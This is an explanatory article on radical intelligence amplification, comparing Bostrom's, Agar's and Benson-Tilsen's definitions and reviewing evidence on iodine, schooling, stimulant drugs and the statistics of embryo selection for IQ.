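# Radical intelligence amplification: what sets it apart from gradual improvement, and the methods Nick Bostrom includes

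## What counts as radical, and which methods Bostrom lists

Radical intelligence amplification is a rise in intelligence, by any method, to well beyond the highest level that any living human reaches. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about it, mostly using the terms "posthuman capacity", "extreme enhancement" and "superintelligence". The methods he considers range from selecting embryos by their genes to copying human brains into software and building artificial intelligence. They belong to a wider category called cognitive enhancement, which covers any extension of the mind's core capacities, large or small, inside the head or outside it. That category also includes non-radical methods such as drinking coffee and using a notebook.

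In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) uses "intelligence" broadly, to include creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book learning. No test measures all of these, but most attempts to say how large an increase counts as "radical" still use IQ.

### IQ and the standard deviation

An IQ score describes a person's rank among other people. Test makers give a test to a large sample and convert the raw marks so that the scores follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, with an average of 100. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average, is 15 points by convention. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115.

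Above the average, IQ scores become rare at an increasing rate as they rise. Roughly one person in 44 scores 130 or more (two standard deviations above the average), one in 740 reaches 145, one in 32,000 reaches 160, and one in a billion reaches 190 (six standard deviations above).

### Brain power as the limit on civilization

Bostrom gives a historical reason for wanting to push people or machines past the top of this scale. He argues that humans dominate the Earth mainly because of their brains rather than their muscles or teeth, and that every invention, theory and philosophical idea has had to pass through some human mind. Human brain power is therefore "arguably" the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. A rate-limiting factor is the slowest step in a process, so speeding up the other steps hardly changes the total time. If Bostrom is right, a gain in intelligence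 would speed up every field that depends on thinking. He adds that such a gain is possible because brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a constant of nature.

He offers this in a couple of sentences and without data. One rough test is whether more brains have brought more progress. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, a reader called PhilGoetz argued that they have not. He counted significant advances on four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists grew by about the same factor, which would mean total output stayed flat. He concluded that the bottleneck is organizational, because the scientific community cannot read, recognize or sensibly fund most of what it produces.

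Other readers replied that earlier scientists had already solved the easy problems. One of them had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, and said that each publishable experiment was far harder than the one before. The same reader asked whether shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged, as PhilGoetz's view seems to imply.

PhilGoetz's figures cannot settle this, because a fall in output per head fits both explanations. They are also weak evidence about Bostrom's claim, which is mainly about raising ability, because they concern more scientists of roughly the same ability. If problems get harder as the easy ones run out, ability may matter more than it used to. If organization is the bottleneck, cleverer individuals would still compete for the same readers and grants. Bostrom partly answers this last problem by counting better institutions as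 a form of greater intelligence.

The 2009 premise that every discovery has to pass through a human mind first is no longer true. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list recent results from AI systems in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. These include a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force. Bostrom expected something of the kind, writing that biological brains might, in the longer run, stop being the main seat of intelligence on Earth.

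### Bostrom's three yardsticks

Bostrom has drawn the line between ordinary and radical in at least three places, each time for a different purpose.

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) asks whether becoming posthuman could be good for a person, so his definition applies to individuals. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the maximum any current human can attain without new technological means. The three general central capacities he names are healthspan, cognition and emotion. Cognition includes memory, reasoning and attention, as well as special faculties such as understanding music, humor or mathematics. A person with an ordinary mind and a 500-year healthspan could therefore be posthuman. The definition does not settle whether a vast memory with nothing else improved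 would be enough. Because the maximum excludes what new technology makes possible, the threshold does not rise each time people acquire a better tool.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls a society's condition posthuman if it has at least one of six features, such as a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. The cognitive feature requires a "large fraction" of people to surpass the "current human maximum" in mental ability by more than two standard deviations. This is his only measure that puts a number on intelligence, and he concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary. The definition also does not specify how people would reach this condition, which could be through biology or some other route, with or without changes to human nature.

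Superintelligence is the most demanding of the three. The 2009 Edge essay defines it as a general intelligence far ahead of even the ablest people in "every significant cognitive domain". The 2014 book *Superintelligence* slightly loosens this to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it excels in only one domain.

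The book then distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. The wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, summarizes the definitions.

- **Speed.** The system does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, as Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, puts it. To such a mind the outside world would seem to crawl.
- **Collective.** Many smaller intellects work together so well that their joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing system.
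- **Quality.** The system is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", in the words of Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

Bostrom measures a collective superintelligence against the collectives that exist now, including companies and states. A large company already outperforms any single person at a great many tasks, so if he measured against individuals instead, humanity would have counted as superintelligent long ago.

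The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished between speed and quality of intelligence two decades before Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than greater speed. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to one human insight.

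Grace gives the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. She suspects that the collective form is mostly a way to get speed or quality, and hardly a third way of being better. In her summary, Bostrom thinks the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at right away, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could create the others.

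### The 2009 line on the IQ scale

The cognitive line in *The Future of Humanity* can be turned into an IQ score with a little arithmetic. Take the "current human maximum" to be the score of the single highest-ranking person among the roughly 8 billion alive. On a normal curve, the point that only one person in 8 billion exceeds lies about 6.3 standard deviations above the average:

100 + 6.3 × 15 ≈ 195

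Two more standard deviations add 30 points and put the threshold at about 225. Bostrom is talking about a large fraction of all people reaching that level. If the curve kept its present shape, only about one person in 25 quadrillion would score that high, so it would take a population about three million times Earth's to expect one.

According to Grace's summary of the book's second chapter, *SRG 4* (2014), Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. If that population had an average IQ of 200 and the usual standard deviation of 15 points, only about one person in twenty would exceed 225. It is unclear whether one in twenty is a "large fraction", so even this population would be a borderline case under the 2009 definition.

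As a measure of ability, though, 225 means very little. IQ is a rank, and above about 195 there is nobody left to rank. To tell 195 from 210, a test maker would need a comparison sample larger than the human race. The bell shape is partly a product of how raw marks are converted to IQ scores, and nobody knows how well it describes the extreme tail. Equal steps in rank also need not correspond to equal steps in ability. Tests have a maximum score, too. Vinge remarked in 1993 that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence, but that would not show that the person was superhuman. Standard deviations are still useful for estimating how rare a person would be today and how much selective breeding or gene editing it would take to produce them, but not for estimating what that person could do.

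Writers on superintelligence stretch the IQ scale anyway, because it makes a vivid picture. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30 and Einstein at 200, with a warning in capitals that IQ does not work like this. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports that Bostrom's book follows the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in suggesting that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

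All such accounts assume that intelligence varies along a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject that assumption for AI, which they expect to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* makes a related criticism, that Bostrom's book says too little about what intelligence is.

Genewein and colleagues also place intelligence on a single line, but they base it on a borrowed theoretical score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Nobody can compute this score exactly, but it helps make sense of the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which one can discuss large differences without setting exact thresholds. They acknowledge that a real system's abilities may be uneven compared with a human's.

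They also require more of a superintelligence than Bostrom did. By their definition, an artificial superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In their example, a machine reliably does better in a year or less than tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They specify a date because better tools make humans more capable, which raises the standard the machine has to beat. Without a cutoff, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one first.

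More recently, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) chose not to define human-level AI or superintelligence precisely, because he thought his argument there did not depend on precise definitions.

### Two other dividing lines, and some hard cases

The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes moderate from radical human enhancement in general, and Blackford (2021) quotes his definitions in *Destiny and Desire*. Moderate enhancement improves significant abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Radical enhancement improves them to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. Agar favors moderate enhancement and opposes radical enhancement. He uses Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997, to mark the limits of what is currently possible. The words "close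 to" allow moderate enhancement to go somewhat beyond these limits, but how far is unclear. Blackford suggests that a drug-assisted 100 meters in 9.2 seconds could be argued either way (Bolt's record is 9.58), whereas running like a cheetah would plainly be radical.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who campaigns for research on making people smarter, defines strong amplification as creating many people who are seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive capability. That is an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach, so there is only about a 1% chance that any such person is alive today. Weak amplification does little to raise humanity's maximum intelligence. His example is getting rid of lead poisoning, which he still thinks should be a priority. He stops at seven standard deviations because he considers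 going further an unnecessary risk.

These definitions give different results in fairly simple cases. One case is a thousand people with an IQ of 205, which lies between the likely human maximum of 195 and the 2009 line of 225. Another is a single person three standard deviations above John von Neumann, the twentieth-century mathematician famous for his quickness. That person would score about 240 if von Neumann stood near the top of the curve. A reader raised the second case in a comment under *SRG 4*, pointing out that such a person could perhaps master any one field better than any human but would lack the time and memory to become expert in all of them.

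| Yardstick | A thousand people at IQ 205 | One person at about IQ 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Posthuman capacity (Bostrom, 2008) | Doubtful: only some 10 points above the likely maximum | Yes |
| Cognitive line for a society (Bostrom, 2009) | No: below 225, and far too few people | No: one person is not a large fraction |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom's 2014 book) | No | No on a strict reading: not ahead in virtually all domains |
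| Radical enhancement (Agar) | Probably moderate, being "close to" the possible | Yes |
| Strong amplification (Benson-Tilsen) | Yes | No: he asks for many people |

Benson-Tilsen would count the thousand people as a complete success, and Agar could consistently welcome them as moderate enhancement. Supporters and opponents of "radical" enhancement thus disagree less in places than the labels suggest, and readers need to check which definition of "radical" a writer is using.

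Several current AI systems outperform every human at some task, but they don't meet any definition that requires breadth, even if they can prove theorems. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

### Size and speed

"Radical" can also describe how quickly a change happens, and this sense causes at least as much confusion. Bostrom separates the speed of a change from its extent with a chart that plots technological development against time, starting in 2007. A lower band marks the human condition, and a band above it marks the posthuman. Two dashed curves reach the same level in the upper band, one by climbing gently over a long period and the other by turning sharply upward and getting there almost at once.

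Bostrom calls the steep curve the singularity hypothesis. Its supporters usually also believe that the steep part will come within a few decades, but he points out that this is a logically distinct claim, since a sudden jump could still be centuries away.

Bostrom's writings contain good examples of both curves. To show what becoming posthuman might be like, he describes a person who first grows healthier and clearer-headed, enjoys Proust more and takes up the saxophone. He says these improvements stay within the natural human range. Later the same person celebrates a 170th birthday, invents new art forms and speaks a language that has developed from English over the past century and can express thoughts that unaugmented humans could not have. The change is very large, but it is spread over several ordinary generations.

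In his 2009 Edge essay, Bostrom describes an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A machine able to redesign itself makes a smarter version, which makes a smarter one still, with each cycle shorter than the last, until "radical superintelligence" arrives within weeks or hours. "Radical" here describes the level of intelligence reached, not the speed of reaching it. Bostrom adds that the transition would be of pivotal importance whether it was abrupt or more gradual.

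Small changes can also be quick. A stimulant may sharpen attention within the hour and leave the person well inside the human range. "Gradual improvement" can therefore mean gains that stay within the present human range or gains that accumulate slowly over decades, and the two don't always occur together. Slow gains that never stopped would eventually become radical in size. The genetic methods are expected to reach radical gains slowly because, as Benson-Tilsen notes, the baby has to grow up, which can give everyone twenty years' warning.

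### The lists of methods

Vinge described four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He called the network and interface methods "Intelligence Amplification", in contrast to artificial intelligence, and thought they would be easier because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as progress in intelligence amplification. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

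Bostrom's list in the Edge essay is longer and includes more everyday methods. It begins with education, better concepts, infant nutrition, sleep, exercise and cleaner air, then moves on to drugs for memory and concentration, and then to genetic selection and genetic engineering. It also includes external aids such as notepads and spreadsheets, and ways of making groups cleverer, such as peer review, the patent system, a norm against personal attacks in scientific argument, and having more people. He then turns to machines, with designs ranging from wholly artificial ones to whole brain emulation, also called uploading, which means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it as software. He does not sort the methods by how far each could go, and he lists notepads and genetic engineering in the same paragraph.

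Chapter 2 of Bostrom's 2014 book sorts the methods into five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, enhancement of biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces (devices that carry signals directly between a brain and a computer), and networks and organizations.

| Method | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2009 essay | Bostrom, 2014 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, nutrition, drugs, everyday tools | Computer tools only | Yes, at length | Yes, for modest gains |
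| Genetic selection and engineering | Only as unspecified "biological science" | Yes | Yes, including many rounds of embryo selection |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Yes | No | Yes, but unlikely to reach superintelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups and networks | Computer networks with their users | Yes, mainly norms and institutions | Yes |

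Vinge left out uploading, but Bostrom deliberately adds it because it allows an explosion of intelligence from quantity alone. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an uploaded mind in minutes and run it faster than the original, without understanding how to make a better mind. Brain-computer interfaces are prominent in Vinge's account but missing from the 2009 essay, and Bostrom discusses them in the book mainly to explain his doubts.

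Other writers have added more methods. Benson-Tilsen includes transplanting lab-grown neurons, connecting distant parts of one brain with electrodes, and treating adult brains with the signaling molecules that govern development. He excludes AI because he wants to produce people who can handle its arrival.

In Grace's summary, Bostrom thinks emulation and biological enhancement are likely to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, and that organizations are already improving slowly. In 2014, the route to artificial intelligence looked less clear to him and more liable to sudden jumps. The number of routes made him confident that at least one would work. A reader commenting on the summary objected that there are fewer routes than this suggests and that they aren't independent, because organizations and human biology have limits and only digital minds have a realistic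 chance of going far beyond anything that exists now. Bostrom's position is closer to this objection than his list of five routes suggests, since by Grace's account he expects most of the other routes to lead to machine superintelligence eventually.

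## Gradual improvement: nutrition, schooling, drugs and tools

Most ways of improving thinking are old and ordinary, and researchers have measured the effects of many of them. They usually report the difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations. One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so an effect of 0.2 corresponds to three points. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

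### Iodine and early nutrition

The body uses iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a fetus's brain needs to develop. Until about 18 to 20 weeks into pregnancy, the fetus relies on its mother's supply. According to *Maternal Iodine Status During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment* (2026), the effects of a shortage range from cretinism, a severe disability of body and mind, to subtler trouble with language and schoolwork.

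Severe iodine deficiency lowers children's IQ substantially. *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine*, a 2012 review, describes a meta-analysis (a pooling of many studies) that covered 12,291 children in China. Children in places with enough natural iodine scored about 12 IQ points higher than children in severely deficient places who received no supplements. Giving iodine to pregnant women in deficient areas raised their children's scores by 8.7 points.

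Young children with iodine deficiency score about 7 to 8 IQ points lower than those who get enough iodine, according to the corrected results of *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under* (2013). Bougma, Aboud and colleagues first reported a gap of 6.9 to 10.2 points, but they had failed to convert one standard error into a standard deviation. Their *Correction* (2014) cut the average effect in the two randomized trials from 0.68 to 0.48 standard deviations. The effects for the four types of study they pooled now range from 0.46 to 0.54.

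The benefit is much less certain where the iodine shortage is mild. Machamba, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnancy on neurocognitive development on offspring*, reviewed four trials and four observational studies and found no significant gain in children's mental development. By contrast, *Interconnected Developmental Trajectories of the Brain, Gut, and Sleep in Early Life* (2026) reports a study of 266 children in which those whose mothers had been mildly short of iodine in pregnancy were still worse at spelling years later. But that study was observational, and *Effect of Iodine Nutrition During Pregnancy and Lactation on Child Cognitive Outcomes* (2025) still calls for proper trials.

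Extra iodine helps only children who are deficient in it. Bostrom has hoped that nutrition could do more than correct deficiencies. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009), a survey of methods and their ethics, cites a trial in which mothers took long-chain fatty acids in late pregnancy and for three months after birth, and their children later did better on cognitive tests. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom (2008) wanted governments to find the best recipe for infant formula and then require it, since even a small lifelong effect would reach a whole population at little cost.

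### Schooling and the rise in test scores

Education is the only enhancement that rich societies already buy on a large scale. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Benson-Tilsen accepts that schooling raises test scores but thinks it is unclear how long the gains last and how general they are.

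Bostrom and Sandberg suggest why the gains from schooling might not be very general. Much of what schools teach is "mental software", such as the rules that let a child multiply numbers without memorizing every product. Psychologists call such acquired knowledge and skill crystallized intelligence. Fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, is harder to raise.

The same doubt applies to the Flynn effect, the rise in raw test scores during the twentieth century. Bostrom and Sandberg put the rate at 2.5 IQ points a decade in most Western countries, and other estimates are closer to three. Since the 1990s the rise has stalled or reversed in several countries, including Norway and Denmark. If three points a decade had been a real gain in general ability, the average person of 1900 would have scored about 70 by the standards of 2000, which is hard to believe because a score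 that low suggests an intellectual disability. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that modern life and schooling mostly changed which kinds of thinking people practice, though better health and nutrition may also have contributed.

Even taken at face value, the rise was slow. At three points a decade, the average would take more than 300 years to go from 100 to 195, the likely score of the most intelligent person alive.

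### Stimulants

Modafinil, methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine have a reputation for making healthy people sharper. Doctors prescribe modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy and the other two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in adults who were not sleep-deprived.

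| Drug | Studies | Overall effect | Abilities with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | Updating of memory (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), inhibitory control (0.27) |
| d-Amphetamine | 10 | None found | None |

If these effects carried over to an IQ test, modafinil would add about two points and methylphenidate about three while the dose lasted. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) pooled 19 trials and found almost the same effect for modafinil, 0.10. Some earlier estimates were far higher. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) quotes an effect of 1.4 for methylphenidate from an older meta-analysis, more than three times the best result in the table.

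Stimulant drugs seem to work mainly by making people more awake and more willing to persevere. Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, used brain scans, test results and school grades from a study of 11,875 children. Children who had taken a stimulant that morning differed from the others in brain regions linked to arousal and reward, much as children who slept longer did, but not significantly in the attention networks. Taking a stimulant was associated with better results on every measure for children with ADHD, and with better grades for children who slept too little. Children with neither problem reacted about a tenth of a second faster on stimulants but did no better at school or on the tests. The study was not a randomized trial, so the children who took stimulants may have differed from the rest in other ways,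 but a small experiment with five healthy adults produced the same brain changes.

The drugs may even make people worse at hard problems. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues had 40 adults pack a virtual knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed under a weight limit. The task is hard because the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of items. Each person did it on each of the three drugs and on a placebo, in separate sessions. They solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on the drugs they worked longer, shuffled items more and ended up with slightly less valuable knapsacks. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones with the placebo. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a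 drug.

Bostrom told Oxford Alumni Magazine in 2009 that he was "fairly skeptical" of the smart drugs then available, and that better memory drugs would probably improve one aspect of thinking while worsening another.

### Large narrow gains and small broad ones

Bostrom and Sandberg noticed that larger gains tend to be narrower. As a rule of thumb, they write, drugs and other biomedical methods improve performance on a typical test task by 10–20%, while mental techniques can improve a narrow skill such as memorizing numbers by 1,000% or more. A 1,000% improvement would take a person from repeating seven digits to repeating 77.

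Many such feats rely on the method of loci, which dates from antiquity. The user imagines walking through a building and leaving a vivid object in each room to represent an item, then retraces the walk to recall the items. The method works by linking material the brain stores badly, such as random digits, to places, which it stores well. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a study that found no systematic anatomical difference between the brains of memory champions and those of ordinary people, but the champions made more use of areas that handle navigation while memorizing. The method does not appear to help in complex everyday activities, where people rarely need to remember long lists of unrelated items.

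A drug, in contrast, might slightly improve performance on every task that depends on working memory. In *Smart Policy*, a later version of Bostrom's paper, Bostrom and Roache (2009) argue that an enhancement's value depends on both how much it improves an ability and how widely useful that ability is. They also warn that laboratory gains may not carry over to real work, since a drug could improve performance on the tested tasks but subtly worsen it on others that nobody measured. A similar effect later appeared in the knapsack experiment.

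Brain-training programs promise broad cognitive gains from practice on a few narrow tasks. Players reliably get better at the games they play, but reviews have mostly found little improvement on other tasks. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compares computer training, exercise and sleep with caffeine, modafinil and methylphenidate, and concludes that the drugs are no more effective. Because the drugs do little for rested adults, this result doesn't show that the training helps much.

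Like memory tricks, external tools improve performance on narrow tasks, but the gains are even larger. A calculator, for example, multiplies far better than any brain but does little else. Bostrom and Sandberg thought that computing had produced the most dramatic advances so far in people's ability to process information. In 2009 they wrote that computers took over storage and retrieval more easily than the knowledge and strategies behind skilled thinking. AI systems have since taken over much of that skilled thinking too, so tools are no longer a clear case of gradual improvement.

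### The 1% drug

A broad gain can be tiny and still be worth having. Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short talk for the Nature podcast, imagines a cheap and perfectly safe drug that improves all-round cognitive performance by 1%. Hardly any user would notice the difference. But Bostrom puts the number of scientists in the world at 10 million, and if all of them benefited, the gain would be

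10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

so the inventor would speed up science by roughly as much as 100,000 new scientists would. Even Einstein or Darwin at their peak, he adds, could not have had such an impact.

This estimate holds only if a scientist who thinks 1% better produces 1% more science, and nobody knows whether that is right. The drug would be worth about 200,000 scientists if output grew with the square of ability, but only about 50,000 if it grew with the square root. It is also unclear what 1% of cognitive performance means. It can't be one IQ point, because the IQ scale has no true zero.

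Earnings offer a rough check on the 1% in Bostrom's example. He cites an estimate that one more IQ point goes with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% for women, so if pay reflected output, a point would be worth more than 1%. But some of that extra pay comes from beating other people to the same good jobs, an advantage that would disappear if everyone gained a point.

*3 Ways to Advance Science*, a version of the talk published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2012), replaces "roughly the same" with "at least the same" and says the real effect would probably be much greater. This may be because small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. If IQ follows a bell curve, raising everyone's by one point would increase the number of people above 160 by about a third. If such people make an outsized share of discoveries, the benefit would be well above 1%.

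The comparison also assumes that the 100,000 recruits would be as productive as existing scientists. If science's main problem is poor organization, as PhilGoetz argued, neither the recruits nor the drug would add much, though their effects might still be about equal.

The weakest assumption is that the drug works on scientists. Stimulants help people who are tired or have attention problems, and in the knapsack experiment the best performers' performance fell the most. A pill that raised the population's average by 1% could have no effect on research.

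Still, the example shows that a gain can matter greatly without being radical. A drug like this would leave everyone within, or barely above, the present human range.

### Whether small gains lead to large ones

Benson-Tilsen thinks it is usually a mistake to start with weak methods and try to develop them into strong ones. He calls a method weak if it adds less than one standard deviation of intelligence, and strong if it adds more than 2.5 (about 38 IQ points). He thinks the hard part is finding out what raises general intelligence at all. Anyone with good evidence that a method does this can probably develop it into a strong one. Most weak proposals lack that evidence, because they improve something narrower, such as alertness, or repair a deficit.

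The methods above mostly fit his description. Once a town has removed the lead from its water, it can't gain by doing so again. Increasing the dose of a stimulant does harm past a certain point. The gains from similar methods may not add up, either. Bostrom and Sandberg describe an experiment in which a cognition-enhancing drug and a stimulating cage each helped rats learn better, but the two together helped no more than one alone.

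Small effects are also hard to detect. People improve at IQ tests with practice, so someone who retakes the test after trying each new supplement learns very little about which ones work. Weak methods also may not be easy to spread. A good night's sleep costs almost nothing, yet Benson-Tilsen estimates that a quarter or more of American adults sleep badly.

Bostrom compares weak and strong methods by counting people with an IQ of at least 160. Suppose a weak method adds half a standard deviation and a random 10% of people use it. Scores of at least 160 become about seven times as common among the users, and the total number of people with such scores rises 1.6-fold. A strong method that adds three standard deviations but reaches only 1% of people multiplies the total by about 50. Very roughly, a weak method needs a hundred times as many users to have the same effect at the top.

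Benson-Tilsen is not very confident in his conclusion, and he acknowledges several points in favor of starting with weak methods. By the same arithmetic, a weak method that reached a tenth of humanity would increase the number of people with IQs above 160 by more than half. General intelligence may also depend on many separate features of the brain, each of which responds only a little to treatment. If so, several weak methods of different kinds could add up to a strong one, and nobody has made a determined, well-documented attempt to find out. Finally, researchers working on stronger methods could use an adult treatment themselves, without waiting for a generation of children to grow up.

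The poor record of smart drugs is also weak evidence about what a deliberate search would find, because it mostly reflects the incidental effects of drugs developed to treat disease. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that regulators license drugs as treatments for diseases, and that every drug on the market when they wrote that had a possible enhancing effect had started as such a treatment. Bostrom and Roache add that academics struggle to get funding for enhancement research unless they tie it to an illness.

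Benson-Tilsen's argument also risks being true by definition. If any weak method with good evidence counts as an early strong method, the remaining weak methods will inevitably look unpromising. He admits that his notion of a weak method is muddled and may have this effect. The argument still offers practical advice, which is to ask whether the reason a method produces a small gain is also a reason to expect a larger gain from a stronger version. Iodine and stimulants fail that test. He thinks the first weak method to pass is choosing among embryos by their genes, because evidence that it works a little is also evidence that stronger genetic methods would work a lot.

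## Choosing among embryos: a single round of genetic selection

Embryo selection lets a couple choose which of their possible children will be born. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilization (IVF), a laboratory uses each embryo's DNA to estimate the child's likely traits, and the parents decide which embryo to implant. The process doesn't edit DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance. Clinics have tested embryos for single-gene diseases and chromosome faults for decades, according to *PEStimate*, a paper on predicting disease risk. Selecting embryos for intelligence is much newer, and several American companies now sell it.

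### From eggs to a ranking

Hormone injections bring several of the woman's eggs to maturity at once, and a doctor collects them for fertilization. Five to seven days later, a technician removes a few cells from the outer layer of each surviving embryo (Capalbo and colleagues, 2024, *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*). A laboratory reads the cells' DNA by lightly sequencing the whole genome or by checking many places where people's DNA commonly differs. Software then combines the result with DNA data from the parents.

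For a single-gene disease, the laboratory only has to look for one faulty gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so the laboratory calculates a polygenic score, which adds the effects up:

score = (copies of variant 1 × its estimated effect) + (copies of variant 2 × its estimated effect) + …

An embryo carries zero, one or two copies of each genetic variant. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. The clinic implants the parents' preferred embryo and, if the pregnancy fails, the next one on their list.

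### The expected best of n

Carl Shulman and Bostrom worked out how much this could raise IQ. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, simulated 10 million couples, according to a summary of their table in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Their results follow from a short formula:

expected gain = (expected best of n) × (spread among siblings) × (accuracy of the score)

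The gain is the difference between the chosen embryo and the couple's average embryo.

The expected best of n, a standard result in statistics, is how far above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve will lie on average. For ten draws, it is 1.54 standard deviations.

Shulman and Bostrom set the standard deviation among siblings at 7.5 points, which the blog post calls conservative. One can derive this number from the whole population's standard deviation of 15 points, which gives a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 225. If genes account for half of the variance, the genetic part is 112.5. Half of that lies between families, which leaves 56.25 between siblings, and the square root of 56.25 is 7.5.

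Accuracy is the correlation between the embryos' scores and their true genetic differences. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. With a perfect predictor, the formula reproduces Shulman and Bostrom's figures.

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

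Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 requires a hundred times as much testing but only about doubles the gain, because a bell curve thins out very quickly. Gwern Branwen explains this in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016) using the chance that the next embryo beats all the earlier ones, which is roughly one in ten after ten embryos and one in a thousand after a thousand. Each new record also tends to beat the old one by less.

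*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) uses an approximation in which the gain from selection is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of embryos. This slightly understates the benefit of very large numbers. Under the approximation, choosing among 1,000 embryos gives 1.7 times the gain of choosing among 10, while the exact figure is 2.1 times.

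In any case, nobody has 1,000 embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle produces three to eight viable ones, with a median of five. Larger numbers would require maturing many immature eggs from a small piece of ovary, or making eggs from other cells. Branwen thinks this is likely to become possible, but Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such techniques were not close to use in human reproduction.

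### How accurate the scores are

A score's accuracy among strangers can overstate how useful it is for choosing among embryos. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that people with similar DNA also tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. Effects of money or schooling can therefore be mistaken for effects of genes. Embryos from one couple would all grow up in the same family, so this part of the score doesn't help to choose between them. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that the proper test is whether the score can predict which of two siblings did better.

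Researchers usually report how much of the total variation in a trait a genetic score explains, and that total includes variation due to upbringing and chance. In 2019 the figure for intelligence was about 4 or 5% among unrelated people. Karavani and colleagues used such a score to select among simulated embryos and found an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points when choosing from five embryos and 3 points when choosing from ten.

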